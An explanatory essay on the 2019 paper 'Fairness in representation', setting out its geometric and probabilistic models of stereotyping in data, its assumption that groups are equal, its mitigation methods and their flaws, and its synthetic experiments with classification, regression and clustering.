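# Sorelle Friedler on stereotyping as a representational harm in machine learning

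## Harms of allocation, harms of representation, and what the 2019 paper measures

Machine-learning systems help to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release on parole. They work from descriptions of people, usually rows of numbers, and a stereotype can distort those descriptions before any system learns from them. In *Fairness in representation*, published at the SIAM International Conference on Data Mining in 2019, Mohsen Abbasi, Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian tried to measure that distortion. They claim that one can write stereotyping as a mathematical function from people's true characteristics to their recorded ones, that algorithms trained on the distorted records produce skewed outcomes for the stereotyped group, and that estimating the distortion makes it possible to remove much of it. All their experiments use synthetic data.

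Friedler is a professor of computer science at Haverford College and, according to her Brookings profile, a co-founder of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). She later worked in the White House science office, where, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sorelle Friedler*, she co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 statement of how automated systems should treat the public.

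### Crawford's distinction

The four authors got the phrase "harms of representation" from a talk by Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher and co-founder of the AI Now Institute. She gave the keynote, "The Trouble with Bias", in December 2017 at NIPS, a machine-learning conference that drew nearly 8,000 researchers to Long Beach, California, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*. Crawford distinguished two ways a biased system can hurt people. It causes an allocative harm when it unfairly gives or withholds an opportunity or resource. Her example, reported in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, was a hypothetical bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. A system causes a representational harm when it helps to "reinforce the subordination of some groups" on the basis of identity, which Crawford held can happen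 even when no one loses a resource.

Crawford cited a 2013 study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney as an example of representational harm. Sweeney found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who sees such an advertisement when looking up an applicant may hire someone else, which would be an allocative harm. Crawford argued that the association also does harm outside hiring, because it affects how people see Black people.

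Allocative harms are also easier to study than representational ones. According to the technology publisher Packt's summary of Crawford's slides, allocative harms are immediate and occur in single transactions that a researcher can count, while representational harms are diffuse, affect attitudes and beliefs slowly, and are hard to define formally. A researcher with the bank's records could quickly compare refusal rates for women and men, but no comparable records show how years of background-check advertisements affect a society's idea of Black people. Yet Crawford placed representational harms at the root of allocative ones.

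Crawford had developed the distinction with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. She lists their joint paper as *The Problem With Bias*, presented in 2017 at SIGCIS, a conference on the history of computing. In a 2018 interview with Microsoft Research, she said the four had gone through the computer-science papers on bias and found them concerned with economic harms, in decisions about jobs, bail and credit. Abbasi and colleagues wanted to work on the neglected representational harms. They chose stereotyping, which they define as assigning to all members of a group characteristics that only some of them have. The types of representational harm on Crawford's slides also included denigration, under-representation and the failure to recognize a group at all.

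### True characteristics and recorded ones

Measuring a distortion requires something undistorted to compare it with. Three of the four authors had already worked on that problem in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016), which uses college admissions as its running example. Suppose an admissions office wants students with grit, meaning roughly passion and perseverance toward a goal. The office can't observe grit directly, but it can give applicants a questionnaire and score their answers. Grit belongs to the *construct space*, the true characteristics on which the office would like to base its decision, and the score belongs to the *observed space*, the measured features that an algorithm receives.

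Each space is a metric space, meaning a set of individuals with a distance between any two of them. In the construct space, that distance correctly captures how alike two people are for the task. An observation process maps each person from the construct space to the observed space. Its distortion is the largest amount by which it changes the distance between any pair. If two applicants have equal grit but score ten points apart, the distance between them has gone from zero to ten, so the distortion is at least ten.

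Friedler and colleagues use the term structural bias for an observation process that distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. This differs from noise, which affects everyone alike and which statisticians know how to handle. They cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, functioned differently for African-American test takers, which casts doubt on how well the scores measure those students' ability.

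The construct space cannot be observed, so measuring structural bias requires an assumption about it. One option is "what you see is what you get", the assumption that SAT scores and grades reflect true ability closely enough. The alternative is We're All Equal (WAE), the assumption that social groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. Friedler and colleagues define this using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one group's distribution into another's. Under WAE, this distance is below some small number for every pair of groups, though individuals may still differ by any amount. An admissions office that accepts WAE must attribute a gap between two groups' average SAT scores to the test or to something else that affected how ability translated into scores.

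One can hold WAE as a belief about the facts or as a policy. In the policy case, the groups may in fact differ by the age of eighteen because of the schools in their neighborhoods, but the college has decided not to count that against anyone. The mathematics is the same either way. A revised version of the framework appeared in Communications of the ACM (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2021). That paper, *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, describes WAE as a device for interpreting observed skew as structural bias, and adds that a construct space holds only the best current understanding of a task.

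Abbasi and colleagues adopt WAE as an axiom, though they concede that it fails in some cases (women are on average shorter than men). They cannot observe what the stereotyped group's data would have looked like without the stereotype, so they rely on the axiom to use the majority group's recorded data instead.

### From depiction to encoding

Crawford defined representational harm by what a system does to a group's standing. When Abbasi and colleagues introduce her idea, they describe it as people being "represented differently in a feature space", before anyone has trained a model. A feature space treats each person as a point, with one coordinate for each recorded attribute. This differs somewhat from Crawford's idea, but the shared word "representation" makes the difference easy to miss. In her talk, it means depiction, such as an advertisement, a photo label, or a page of image results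 for "CEO". In the 2019 paper, it means encoding, the step that turns a person into a list of numbers, which software may process without anyone looking at it.

The two senses overlap in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software learns from large bodies of text to represent words. A 2016 study found gender stereotypes in the distances between pronouns and occupations in such an embedding. Crawford used work of this kind as an example of stereotyping, and Abbasi and colleagues cite it too. The borrowing therefore has some basis, though their own models apply to data about people, not to words.

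Abbasi and colleagues' models make stereotyping measurable. Their geometric model has a strength, alpha, that runs from 0 (no stereotyping) to 1 (everyone in the group looks like one chosen member, the exemplar), and their probabilistic model has its own strength, rho. Researchers can use these numbers to test how much distortion it takes to change an algorithm's decisions. The approach also directs attention to an earlier stage, the input data. According to Abbasi and colleagues, most research on algorithmic fairness had measured bias through outcomes, and even the methods that altered input data did so to get fairer outcomes, without studying the skew in the data for its own sake. They suggest that skew might enter the data when police officers who stereotype by race watch some people more closely and so record more of their offenses. It might also enter when a designer leaves out the features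 that tell group members apart, which makes those members look more alike than they are. Researchers could check for either problem before training a model.

Another argument for writing the assumptions down applies to formalization in general. Barocas (2019), one of Crawford's co-authors on the 2017 paper, told his audience in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that formalization can make explicit the beliefs, values and goals behind a project. WAE is a fair example, since a reader who thinks it false for some data set knows exactly which step to reject.

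The formulas leave out a great deal, most obviously the audience. Neither alpha nor rho depends on who sees the data or what they come to believe. The formulas also leave out history and power. Swapping the labels "minority" and "majority" would not change the algebra, whatever either group has lived through. The formulas also treat the categories themselves as given. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) repeats the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann's objection that treating identity as an objective feature in a multidimensional space obscures how technical and social systems help produce the categories. In her keynote, Crawford asked of attempts to scrub data until they are neutral, "whose idea of neutrality is at work?" For the 2019 method, the answer would have to be the majority's, as its members appear in the existing data.

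### Where the harm happens

Abbasi and colleagues write that they believe stereotypes are harms "independent of their implications for the machine learning process", and that stereotyped data also produce unequal outcomes. They do not argue for the belief that stereotypes are harms in themselves, and what they demonstrate concerns outcomes. Their measure is still consistent with that belief, because alpha and rho describe the data regardless of any later decision. In one of their examples, the stereotype that Asians are good at math inflates the records of Asian applicants, so a hiring algorithm may invite more of them to interview. Even if the group gains interviews, the records misdescribe its members.

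In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) look for harm in the effects of a misdescription rather than in the misdescription itself. They surveyed existing definitions of representational harm and found that most were "behaviorist", meaning that they defined it by how people act toward a group, for instance with hate or discrimination, and left out mental effects. Chien and Danks want to include changes in thought, feeling and emotion that may end in harm. They imagine an applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rates as a credit risk but who gets the loan anyway. If the applicant comes to think less of themselves, they have still suffered a representational harm. In another case, a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets a list of men, and Chien and Danks ask whether a girl who plays would now think a soccer career less open to her.

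They base measurement on questionnaires that psychologists have validated, such as the Social Phobia Inventory for social anxiety. They admit that researchers would need answers from before and after contact with a system, might have to follow people for years or decades, and would often still have to infer changes in people's minds from their behavior.

By this standard, alpha measures a possible cause of harm rather than harm itself. That is a little odd, since Abbasi and colleagues based both 2019 models on research into human judgment, which places the distortion in the mind of the person doing the stereotyping. They moved it into the data. Chien and Danks start with the people who encounter a system's output. Neither paper follows a stereotype all the way from the prejudiced observer, through the data set, the trained model and its output, to the discouraged user.

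The 2019 definition avoids an objection that Chien and Danks raise against other definitions, but only if WAE is not assumed. They object that a negative association is not always wrong. Depicting less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy accurately, and deleting the association could lead a lender to approve people without the support they need. Under the 2019 definition, stereotyping is a departure from the construct space, so an accurate association is not a stereotype. But assuming WAE rules out any sizable true difference between the groups, so a real difference in the ability to repay would count as distortion.

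Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, trace much of the confusion to the word "harm", which writers use both for what a system does and for the effects of what it does. They separate the two using the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of how people do things by speaking. When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", they make a request, and the arrival of the salt is an effect of that request. Corvi and colleagues compare stereotyping to the request and the harm to its effect. They define the harm as the real-world entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, an ordering of people or groups that distributes power, status and resources unequally.

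The definition thus includes power again, but the account of stereotyping itself is surprisingly close to the 2019 models. Corvi and colleagues say that a system stereotypes when its output presents the members of a group as similar to one another and different from other groups, and treats the shared trait as a sign of being an authentic member. Pulling everyone toward an exemplar makes the members look similar. The probabilistic model exaggerates the difference between groups by inflating whatever is more common inside the group than outside it. Authenticity is the only element with no counterpart in the formulas. Corvi and colleagues also count flattering stereotypes, so the math example would qualify if it appeared in generated text.

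Corvi and colleagues' account also makes entrenchment hard to check for separately, because they hold that it always occurs at the moment a system generates the output. Effects on beliefs and feelings, by their account, may come then or later. Chien and Danks had already complained that definitions of representational harm leave causation implicit. The account is also narrower in scope. It deals with generated language and particular outputs, and Corvi and colleagues say that they have not taken an approach based on distributions, so a table of job applicants falls outside its intended scope.

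An invented case shows how these positions differ. A company's application form records the women who apply as more alike than they are, and someone deletes the file before any person reads it or any model trains on it. Alpha for that file is above zero. Chien and Danks would find nobody whose thoughts or feelings had changed, and Corvi and colleagues would find no output. The remark about independent harms, taken literally, could mean that the file wronged those women anyway. It seems more natural to call the file a hazard and alpha a measure of that hazard.

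### The danger of a formula, and a reply

Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the paper discussed here, also co-wrote *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), which warns against this kind of work. It describes five traps for researchers who try to make machine learning fair. One of them, the Formalism Trap, is expecting a mathematical definition to capture everything that a social concept means. Fairness, for example, can depend on procedure and context, and its meaning remains contested. In the paper's legal example, an employer who fires someone because of race has broken the law, while an employer who does so for another reason may not have. The outcome is identical, so a measure of outcomes alone cannot separate the two cases.

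Without rejecting mathematics, Selbst and colleagues worry about "rhetorical closure", in which people working on a problem declare it solved because they have redefined it as something a computer can solve. Their subject is fairness and discrimination, but the worry applies fairly easily to stereotyping. A company could report an alpha near zero and announce that its data contain no stereotypes, while its image search still returns men in suits for "CEO". They also mention WAE as an assumption that holds in some social settings and not in others, so a designer cannot carry it over from hiring to criminal risk assessment without examining it. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that no metric captures how an algorithm interacts with local violence and geography.

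The best defense of the 2019 paper is the modest claim that a partial measure can still detect one mechanism. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges the charge that technical work often treats an unjust status quo as fixed, and defends a diagnostic role for computing, in which measurement helps to show a problem without claiming to cure it. When alpha is used as a diagnostic, a high value is a reason to find out who collected the data and which features they left out. A low value doesn't rule out representational harm, because alpha doesn't measure slurs, erasure or offensive labels.

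Even the positive finding depends on WAE, under which a gap between two groups counts as distortion whether it began with a prejudiced observer, a bad school or a true difference. The data alone are not enough to identify the cause, so people who know the setting are needed. In her interview with Microsoft Research, Crawford said that anyone designing a system for criminal justice should work side by side with the people who have done the most important work in that field.

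## Two mathematical models of stereotyping and a method for reversing it

Abbasi and colleagues devised the geometric (exemplar) model and took the probabilistic one from four economists. Each model sets the strength of stereotyping with a single parameter, alpha or rho, so anyone who can estimate that parameter can try to reverse the stereotyping.

### Pulling a group toward one member

If c is the exemplar's point in the feature space, the model replaces the point p of every member of the stereotyped group with

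p_alpha = (1 − alpha)p + alpha c

Each person moves a fraction alpha of the way to the exemplar, and the majority group's points stay where they are. Suppose three members of a group have test scores of 2, 4 and 9, the exemplar is the person who scored 9, and alpha is 0.5. The other two move halfway to 9, so the recorded scores are 5.5, 6.5 and 9, and the mean rises from 5 to 7. The members also look more alike, because the gap between any two of them has halved, which reduces the variance to a quarter of what it was.

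The spread shrinks whoever the exemplar is, but the mean moves only if the exemplar differs from it. If the exemplar is an average member, the group could become almost uniform while its mean stayed at 5. The effect is similar if c is the group's mean rather than a real person. That version resembles psychologists' prototype model, in which people compare group members with an abstract picture of the typical one. Setting alpha to 1 as well gives the economists' account of statistical discrimination, in which an employer who can't judge an applicant's productivity uses the average for the applicant's group.

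In a variant of the model, only some features move toward the exemplar's values. Suppose the exemplar scores 9 in math and 3 in sports, and another member scores 4 and 7. If the stereotype concerns only math and alpha is 0.5, that member's math score becomes 6.5 and the sports score stays at 7.

The model is deliberately simple. It has one exemplar, although psychologists who study exemplars hold that a group may have several and that the situation determines which one comes to mind. It also applies the same alpha to everyone. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that stereotypes may affect some people, such as celebrities, less than others, and that alpha could depend on a person's distance from the exemplar. They acknowledge that nobody has validated this geometric model with human subjects.

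### Exaggerating what is distinctive

*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) introduced the probabilistic model, which builds on the idea of representativeness from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common in that group than in some comparison group, even if most members lack it. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, but that is the age bracket in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States. People therefore think of that bracket first and overestimate how old Floridians are.

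For a trait t, the ratio lambda(t) is the share of the group with the trait divided by the share outside the group. Writing G for the group, the perceived frequency is

p'(t|G) = p(t|G) lambda(t)^rho / [sum over s of p(s|G) lambda(s)^rho]

The model multiplies each true frequency by its ratio raised to the power rho, then divides by the sum of these products over all possible traits s so that the results add up to 100%. Suppose 60% of a group and 40% of everyone else are good at math. The ratio is 1.5 for being good at math and about 0.67 for not being good at it. People perceive the true 60% when rho is 0, about 77% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2, and over 99.9% when it is 10. The model has a "kernel of truth" because it only exaggerates real differences. If the two groups had the same frequencies, every ratio would be 1 and rho would have no effect.

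Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea on people. In one experiment, 301 participants looked for 15 seconds at 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys in colored T-shirts, answered some unrelated questions, and then said which color was most common in each group. In the control condition, each group wore 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. In the other condition, the boys' green shirts were blue, which made green distinctive of girls even though the girls' shirts were the same. The share of participants who wrongly picked the less common color was 35% in the control condition and 46% in the other.

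The experiments, which had more than 1,000 participants in total, gave mixed results. The effect went in the predicted direction in five of six samples with designs like the T-shirt one, but in only three of five samples where the traits had a natural order. Political surveys gave more consistent results. In 109 of 111 comparisons, people thought the typical liberal and the typical conservative were further apart than they actually were.

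This is decent evidence that people exaggerate distinctive traits, but weaker evidence for the formula above, which Bordalo and colleagues offer as one convenient version among several. For the political data, they used linear approximations and a version in which people forget the least representative positions. They also report that many studies have found beliefs about race and gender roughly accurate, while others have found that people exaggerate or underestimate the differences. These mixed findings on race bear on Abbasi and colleagues' main example, the stereotype that Asians are good at math.

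In the original model by Bordalo and colleagues, people distort their picture of both groups, but Abbasi and colleagues leave the majority's frequencies unchanged. With rho at 1, the original model would lower the majority's perceived share from 40% to about 23%. People would perceive a true gap of 20 percentage points as 54, compared with 37 in the 2019 version.

### Do the two models share a form?

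Abbasi and colleagues argue that both models are cases of one linear form,

v(p') = A v(p) + B

where v is a reversible transformation of the data, A multiplies the result and B is added to it. The exemplar model fits easily: v leaves the data as they are, A is 1 − alpha, and B is alpha c. For the probabilistic model they take v to be the logarithm. Written out in full, that gives

ln p'(t|G) = (1 + rho) ln p(t|G) − rho ln p(t|not G) − ln S

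where S is the sum in the denominator of the earlier formula. The multiplier A is 1 + rho, and everything after the first term has to be B. But S contains the group's own frequencies, so B changes whenever the data change. Strictly speaking, the transformation isn't linear even in logarithms.

A small change repairs the argument. S is the same for every trait, so it cancels when one trait's logarithm is subtracted from another's. For a yes-or-no trait, let L be the log-odds, the logarithm of the share with the trait divided by the share without it. Then

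L' = (1 + rho) L(group) − rho L(others)

This is the exemplar formula with −rho in place of alpha and the other group in place of the exemplar. The exemplar model shrinks differences within a group by multiplying them by a number below one, while the representativeness model stretches the difference between groups by multiplying it by a number above one.

Alpha moves each person's record by a definite amount, while rho changes a group's frequencies without determining whose records are wrong. An alpha of 0.5 and a rho of 0.5 therefore can't be compared as amounts of stereotyping.

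### Working back from the records

An analyst who knew alpha and the exemplar c could reverse the exemplar model by subtracting alpha c from each recorded point and dividing by 1 − alpha. But the analyst can't determine either from the records alone, because any choice of group member as exemplar and any alpha below 1 give a set of original scores that would have led to exactly these records. Choosing among these sets requires an outside assumption. Abbasi and colleagues use WAE, the assumption that the groups have nearly the same true distribution, and require the minority's original mean to lie within a small tolerance of the majority's recorded mean.

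Since every point moves by the same rule, the recorded minority mean lies on the straight line between the original mean and the exemplar. The exemplar must therefore lie beyond the recorded mean, on the side away from the majority. The tolerance allows the original mean to fall anywhere in a ball around the majority's mean, so the possible exemplars lie in a cone that opens away from the ball. For each group member inside the cone, the algorithm computes the smallest alpha that would put the original mean inside the ball. It returns the member with the lowest alpha, which Abbasi and colleagues describe as the most conservative choice.

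In the example, the recorded scores are 5.5, 6.5 and 9, with a mean of 7. Let the majority's mean be 5 and the tolerance 0.5. The only score above 7 is 9, and the nearest acceptable original mean is 5.5. Moving the mean from 5.5 to 7 covers 1.5 of the 3.5 points between 5.5 and 9, so alpha is about 0.43. Undoing that much pull gives 2.875, 4.625 and 9. These are close to the true scores of 2, 4 and 9 but not exact, because the method stops as soon as the mean is within the tolerance.

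The results depend heavily on that tolerance, and Abbasi and colleagues give no rule for setting it. With a tolerance of 0, the method recovers an alpha of 0.5 and the original scores exactly. At 1, alpha falls to about 0.33 and the scores become 3.75, 5.25 and 9. At 2, the method finds no stereotyping.

The reliance on means causes other problems. Suppose the exemplar for the same three people is the one who scored 4. With alpha again at 0.5, the records become 3, 4 and 6.5. Their mean of 4.5 is already within 0.5 of the majority's, so the smallest consistent alpha is zero, even though the group has lost three quarters of its variance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the method detects stereotyping, but it picks the person whose record is 3 as the exemplar and estimates alpha at 0.21. Searching for the smallest alpha favors extreme members, because a smaller alpha is enough to shift the mean by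 a given amount when the exemplar is far from it. Abbasi and colleagues define WAE over the whole distribution, so they could have compared the groups' variances too. If the majority's variance matched the minority's original variance, the drop to a quarter would give an alpha of 0.5 in both examples.

### If the groups really differ

Suppose that nobody stereotyped anyone and the three people really scored 5.5, 6.5 and 9. The method would still estimate an alpha of 0.43 and wrongly change the lowest score from 5.5 to 2.875. A better search wouldn't help, because the distorted and undistorted groups have identical records, and only WAE, which is false in this case, distinguishes them.

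Abbasi and colleagues concede that height is an exception to WAE, and the algorithm could produce odd results when applied to it. Given a table of women's and men's heights and a small tolerance, the algorithm would choose the shortest woman as the exemplar and make all the others taller. The researchers adopt WAE anyway, partly because they see it as implicit in much of the literature on statistical discrimination.

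Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, call both WAE and its rival, "what you see is what you get", "unlikely to be true in practice". In an earlier version, *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (2018), they calculate how much accuracy a model can lose when WAE is wrongly assumed. A model that must give favorable results to two groups at equal rates loses accuracy in proportion to the true difference between them. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other have the relevant trait, the model's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can't exceed 90%. They also mention *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court held that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by discarding the results of a valid job-related test because of a racial gap in them. These points concern predictions and decisions, but an employer who changed one group's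 test scores because they assumed WAE would run similar risks.

Yeom and Tschantz propose a compromise that treats some fraction of the recorded gap between groups as real. A fraction of zero is WAE, and a fraction of one treats the whole gap as real. (They call the fraction alpha, but it is unrelated to the strength of stereotyping.) The model loses accuracy if the fraction is too low, and may still make a true difference look bigger than it is if the fraction is too high. They would choose the fraction through "social research and public dialogue".

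The tolerance in the 2019 method already serves roughly this purpose. In the example, it determines how much of the two-point gap remains, so a tolerance of 1 amounts to treating half of the gap as real. Describing it this way makes clear that setting the tolerance is a judgment about the world, which people should debate.

Yeom and Tschantz do not propose an algorithm for removing unfair gaps, which they think would treat the symptom rather than the cause. They regard a failed test as a reason to investigate the data and features.

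### The inverse for representativeness

WAE fits awkwardly with the representativeness model. If the groups had exactly the same true frequencies, there would be no difference for rho to exaggerate and nothing to undo. Abbasi and colleagues therefore let each true ratio lambda(t) differ from 1 by up to the tolerance, and attribute the rest of the recorded difference to rho. They take the largest recorded ratio, which they write as lambda'(t), and find the smallest rho that could have produced it:

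rho = (ln max lambda'(t) − tolerance) / (2 × tolerance)

The remaining task is to recover the true frequencies. The paper's equation 3.5 gives the relation between the recorded and true ratios, with S again standing for the sum over traits:

lambda'(t) = lambda(t)^(1 + rho) / S

Raising lambda'(t) to the power 1/(1 + rho) undoes the exponent and gives the true ratios up to a common factor. Each ratio is one group's frequency divided by the other's, so multiplying it by the other group's frequency for that trait gives the first group's frequency, up to the same factor. Rescaling the frequencies to add up to 100% removes that factor.

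In their January 2019 preprint, Abbasi and colleagues print the exponent as 1/rho. The last step of their procedure also rescales the ratios directly, without multiplying by the other group's frequencies. The proceedings version may differ. The table shows the results of both procedures for the math example, where the true share is 60%, assuming rho is known.

| rho | Perceived share | Share recovered with 1/(1 + rho) and the other group's frequencies | Share recovered by the preprint's steps |
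|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 60% | 84% |
| 2 | 88% | 60% | 77% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 60% | 71% |

At rho = 1, the printed steps make the distortion worse. At higher values they remove some of it, so an experiment could show an improvement even with the wrong formula. The missing multiplication is the more serious error. If 10% of both groups had a trait and there was no distortion, both ratios would be 1 and the printed procedure would return 50% instead of 10%.

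Even the corrected inverse needs a good estimate of rho. In one example, a rho of 1 produces records in which 77% of the group appear to be good at math. From those records, a tolerance of 0.5 gives an estimated rho of about 0.16 and a recovered share of 73%, while a tolerance of 0.1 gives about 2.8 and 51%.

The procedure also needs accurate records of the majority. If Bordalo and colleagues are right that people have a distorted picture of both groups, the other group's share would appear in the data as 23%. The corrected formula, given the true rho of 1, would then return 50% for a group whose real share is 60%.

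## How stereotyped data changed algorithms' results in the paper's experiments

Abbasi and colleagues fed stereotyped data to three common algorithms: a classifier, a regression and a clustering method. They distorted the classifier's data with the representativeness model and the other two data sets with the exemplar model. For each algorithm, they observed how the results changed as they strengthened the stereotyping, then repeated the experiment after mitigation. They invented all the people in the data and report the results mostly as graphs, so the directions of the effects are clearer than their sizes.

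### Naive Bayes and the interview list

To decide whether an applicant should get an interview, a Naive Bayes classifier takes the share of past applicants who got one and multiplies it by the frequency of each of the new applicant's attributes among those interviewed. It does the same for past rejections and picks the outcome with the larger product. The method is "naive" because it assumes that the attributes are independent of one another within each class.

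Abbasi and colleagues argue that a stereotype breaks the assumption that features are independent given the class. If the people who collect the data believe that Asians are good at math, then the recorded frequency of "good at math" among interviewees depends on whether they are Asian. Abbasi and colleagues therefore replace Pr(math | class) in the product with Pr(math | Asian, class). The stereotype inflates this probability, which can change the decision, but the argument doesn't show how much results change.

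The researchers generated 2,000 applicants and used half for training and half for testing. Each applicant had three yes-or-no attributes. One recorded whether the applicant was Asian, one was random and irrelevant, and the third was "good at math", which helped an applicant get an interview and was more common among Asians from the start. As rho rose in whole steps from 1 to 10, the classifier selected more Asian applicants, while the other group's results did not change. The pattern held for several values of lambda, the ratio between the two groups' true frequencies.

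Simple counting probably explains most of this. Applicants have only three yes-or-no attributes, which allow eight combinations, and the classifier makes the same decision for everyone with the same combination. Suppose it selects everyone recorded as good at math and no one else, and that 60% of Asian applicants and 40% of the others really are good at math. Of about 500 Asian applicants in the test half, it would select 300 without stereotyping, about 386 at a rho of 1, and nearly all at a rho of 10. It would select 200 of the others in every case, because their records stay the same.

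A flattering stereotype also distorts outcomes, because the extra interviews go to people whose records overstate their math ability. Nobody else loses an interview, but only because the classifier has no limit on how many people it can select. An employer with 500 interview slots would have to turn away some non-Asian applicants to make room for them.

Mitigation greatly reduced the effect of stereotyping on the number of Asians selected. However, the procedure recovers only a group's frequencies, and Abbasi and colleagues don't explain how they turned these back into applicants for the classifier to judge. The classifier could select the right number of Asians but still pick some of the wrong people.

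The researchers also report that mitigation fails when lambda is 1.5 and rho is 10. With the 60% and 40% shares, the model would record only about one Asian applicant in 5,000 as not good at math. The data set has about 1,000 Asian applicants, so most likely none would be recorded that way. Almost any true share could produce a recorded share of 100%, so no formula can recover the original.

### Linear regression, analyzed one way and tested another

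Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. It chooses the weights, or coefficients, that make the squared errors as small as possible. If X is the table of features, with one row per person, and y is the list of outcomes, the coefficients are

beta = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Abbasi and colleagues ask what happens to beta when stereotyping pulls one feature of the minority group toward an exemplar and leaves y alone. A lender would be in this position if its files understated one group's job stability but recorded correctly who repaid. To get from the old inverse to the new one, they use the Woodbury formula, a standard identity for updating the inverse of a matrix:

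(A + UCV)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹U(C⁻¹ + VA⁻¹U)⁻¹VA⁻¹

Their preprint omits the inverse on the middle bracket. They conclude that one part of the new coefficients changes linearly with alpha and the other quadratically.

The quadratic claim fails either way. If one follows the formula as printed, the correction contains powers of alpha up to at least the fourth. With the missing inverse restored, alpha also appears in a denominator, so each coefficient is a ratio of two polynomials. A small case makes this visible. Let there be one feature x and no constant term, let everyone's outcome equal x, let the two groups have the same sum of squared x values, and let the exemplar's x be 0. Then

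beta' = (2 − alpha) / (1 + (1 − alpha)²)

The coefficient starts at 1, rises to 1.2 when alpha is 0.5, and returns to 1 when alpha is 1. When alpha is 0.5, the model predicts 1.2x for a majority member whose true outcome is x, and 0.6x for a minority member with the same outcome. This still supports the broader point that distorting one group's features can make predictions less accurate for everyone, including people with accurate records.

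The experiment doesn't test this. The researchers generated 2,000 people with a random group label and three features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome followed

y = −x3 + 2x4 + noise

with noise between −0.1 and 0.1, and x2 played no part. They chose the person with the lowest y as the exemplar and moved all three features of the unprivileged group toward that person's values. Then they recomputed y from the moved features. The relation between features and outcome was therefore the same as before, and the coefficients barely moved. What changed was the predictions for the unprivileged group, which fell in a straight line as alpha rose.

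That line follows from the set-up, because a weighted sum of features that change linearly also changes linearly. The average prediction starts at 0.5 and the exemplar's prediction is close to the minimum of −1, so the group's average should be near −0.2 at an alpha of 0.5.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of bias that match the two halves of the regression study. With measurement bias, the recorded features are wrong but the outcomes depend on the true ones, as in the 2019 analysis. With historical bias, the outcomes depend on the biased features, as in the 2019 experiment. Adriaensen and colleagues point out that in the historical case a model may learn the correct rule from biased data, and will predict fairly if it later receives unbiased features. The regression in the experiment learned the correct rule, and the gap between the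 groups came from the distorted features it received at prediction time.

The gap in average predictions shrank after mitigation, but this was close to guaranteed. The mitigation moves the unprivileged group's mean features to within a small tolerance of the other group's, and a linear model's average prediction depends only on the mean features. As long as the coefficients hold steady, the gap must close, even if the method picks the wrong exemplar and alpha or the groups truly differed before stereotyping.

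### Clustering

Clustering algorithms sort points into groups without using labels. K-means looks for the division that minimizes the sum of squared distances between points and the centers of their clusters. Abbasi and colleagues give no formal analysis here, because moving some points can change the best division in ways that are hard to predict. They argue informally that moving one social group's points closer together makes clusters more uniform in group identity, and that an exemplar far from the rest increases the sum of squared distances.

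The artificial population formed two clouds of points centered on (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both directions. Each cloud contained half of the privileged group and half of the unprivileged group. The researchers picked an arbitrary unprivileged person as the exemplar and moved the rest of the unprivileged group toward that person.

They scored the results using the Rand index and balance. The Rand index measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of points belongs together. Balance, which comes from *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), is the ratio of the smaller social group to the larger one within a cluster, and a clustering's score is that of its worst cluster. A score of 1 means every cluster has equal numbers of both groups, and 0 means at least one cluster contains only one group.

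Both scores fell as alpha grew, with a strong effect at the larger values. A case with the exemplar in the middle of the upper cloud shows why. At a low alpha, the unprivileged people from the lower cloud move upward but remain closer to their old neighbors. Somewhere past the halfway point, k-means assigns them to the upper cluster. The lower cluster then contains only privileged people, so balance drops from about 1 to 0. The Rand index, measured against the original clouds, drops from nearly 1 to about 0.63 because a quarter of the population has switched clusters.

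One could instead force the clusters to be balanced. Chierichetti and colleagues first form "fairlets", small sets of nearby points with the required mix of groups, and then cluster the fairlets. A fairlet stays together even if one of its members is closer to another cluster's center. As *On the cost of essentially fair clusterings* (2018) notes, every fair clustering is also a permissible ordinary one, so the best fair clustering can never have points closer overall to their cluster centers than the best ordinary one. In the original two clouds, the rule adds almost nothing to these distances because the natural clusters are already mixed. Once stereotyping has moved the unprivileged group into one corner, the rule puts people whose records are far apart in the same cluster, which increases the distances.

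The 2019 experiment found this higher clustering cost, but the two methods had equal costs after mitigation. The comparison is slightly imprecise because Chierichetti and colleagues designed their method to minimize the largest distance to a center or the sum of the distances, while k-means minimizes squared distances. Abbasi and colleagues also don't specify which cost they plotted. Still, a mismatch in objectives can't fully explain the gap, because the gap disappeared when the data were repaired.

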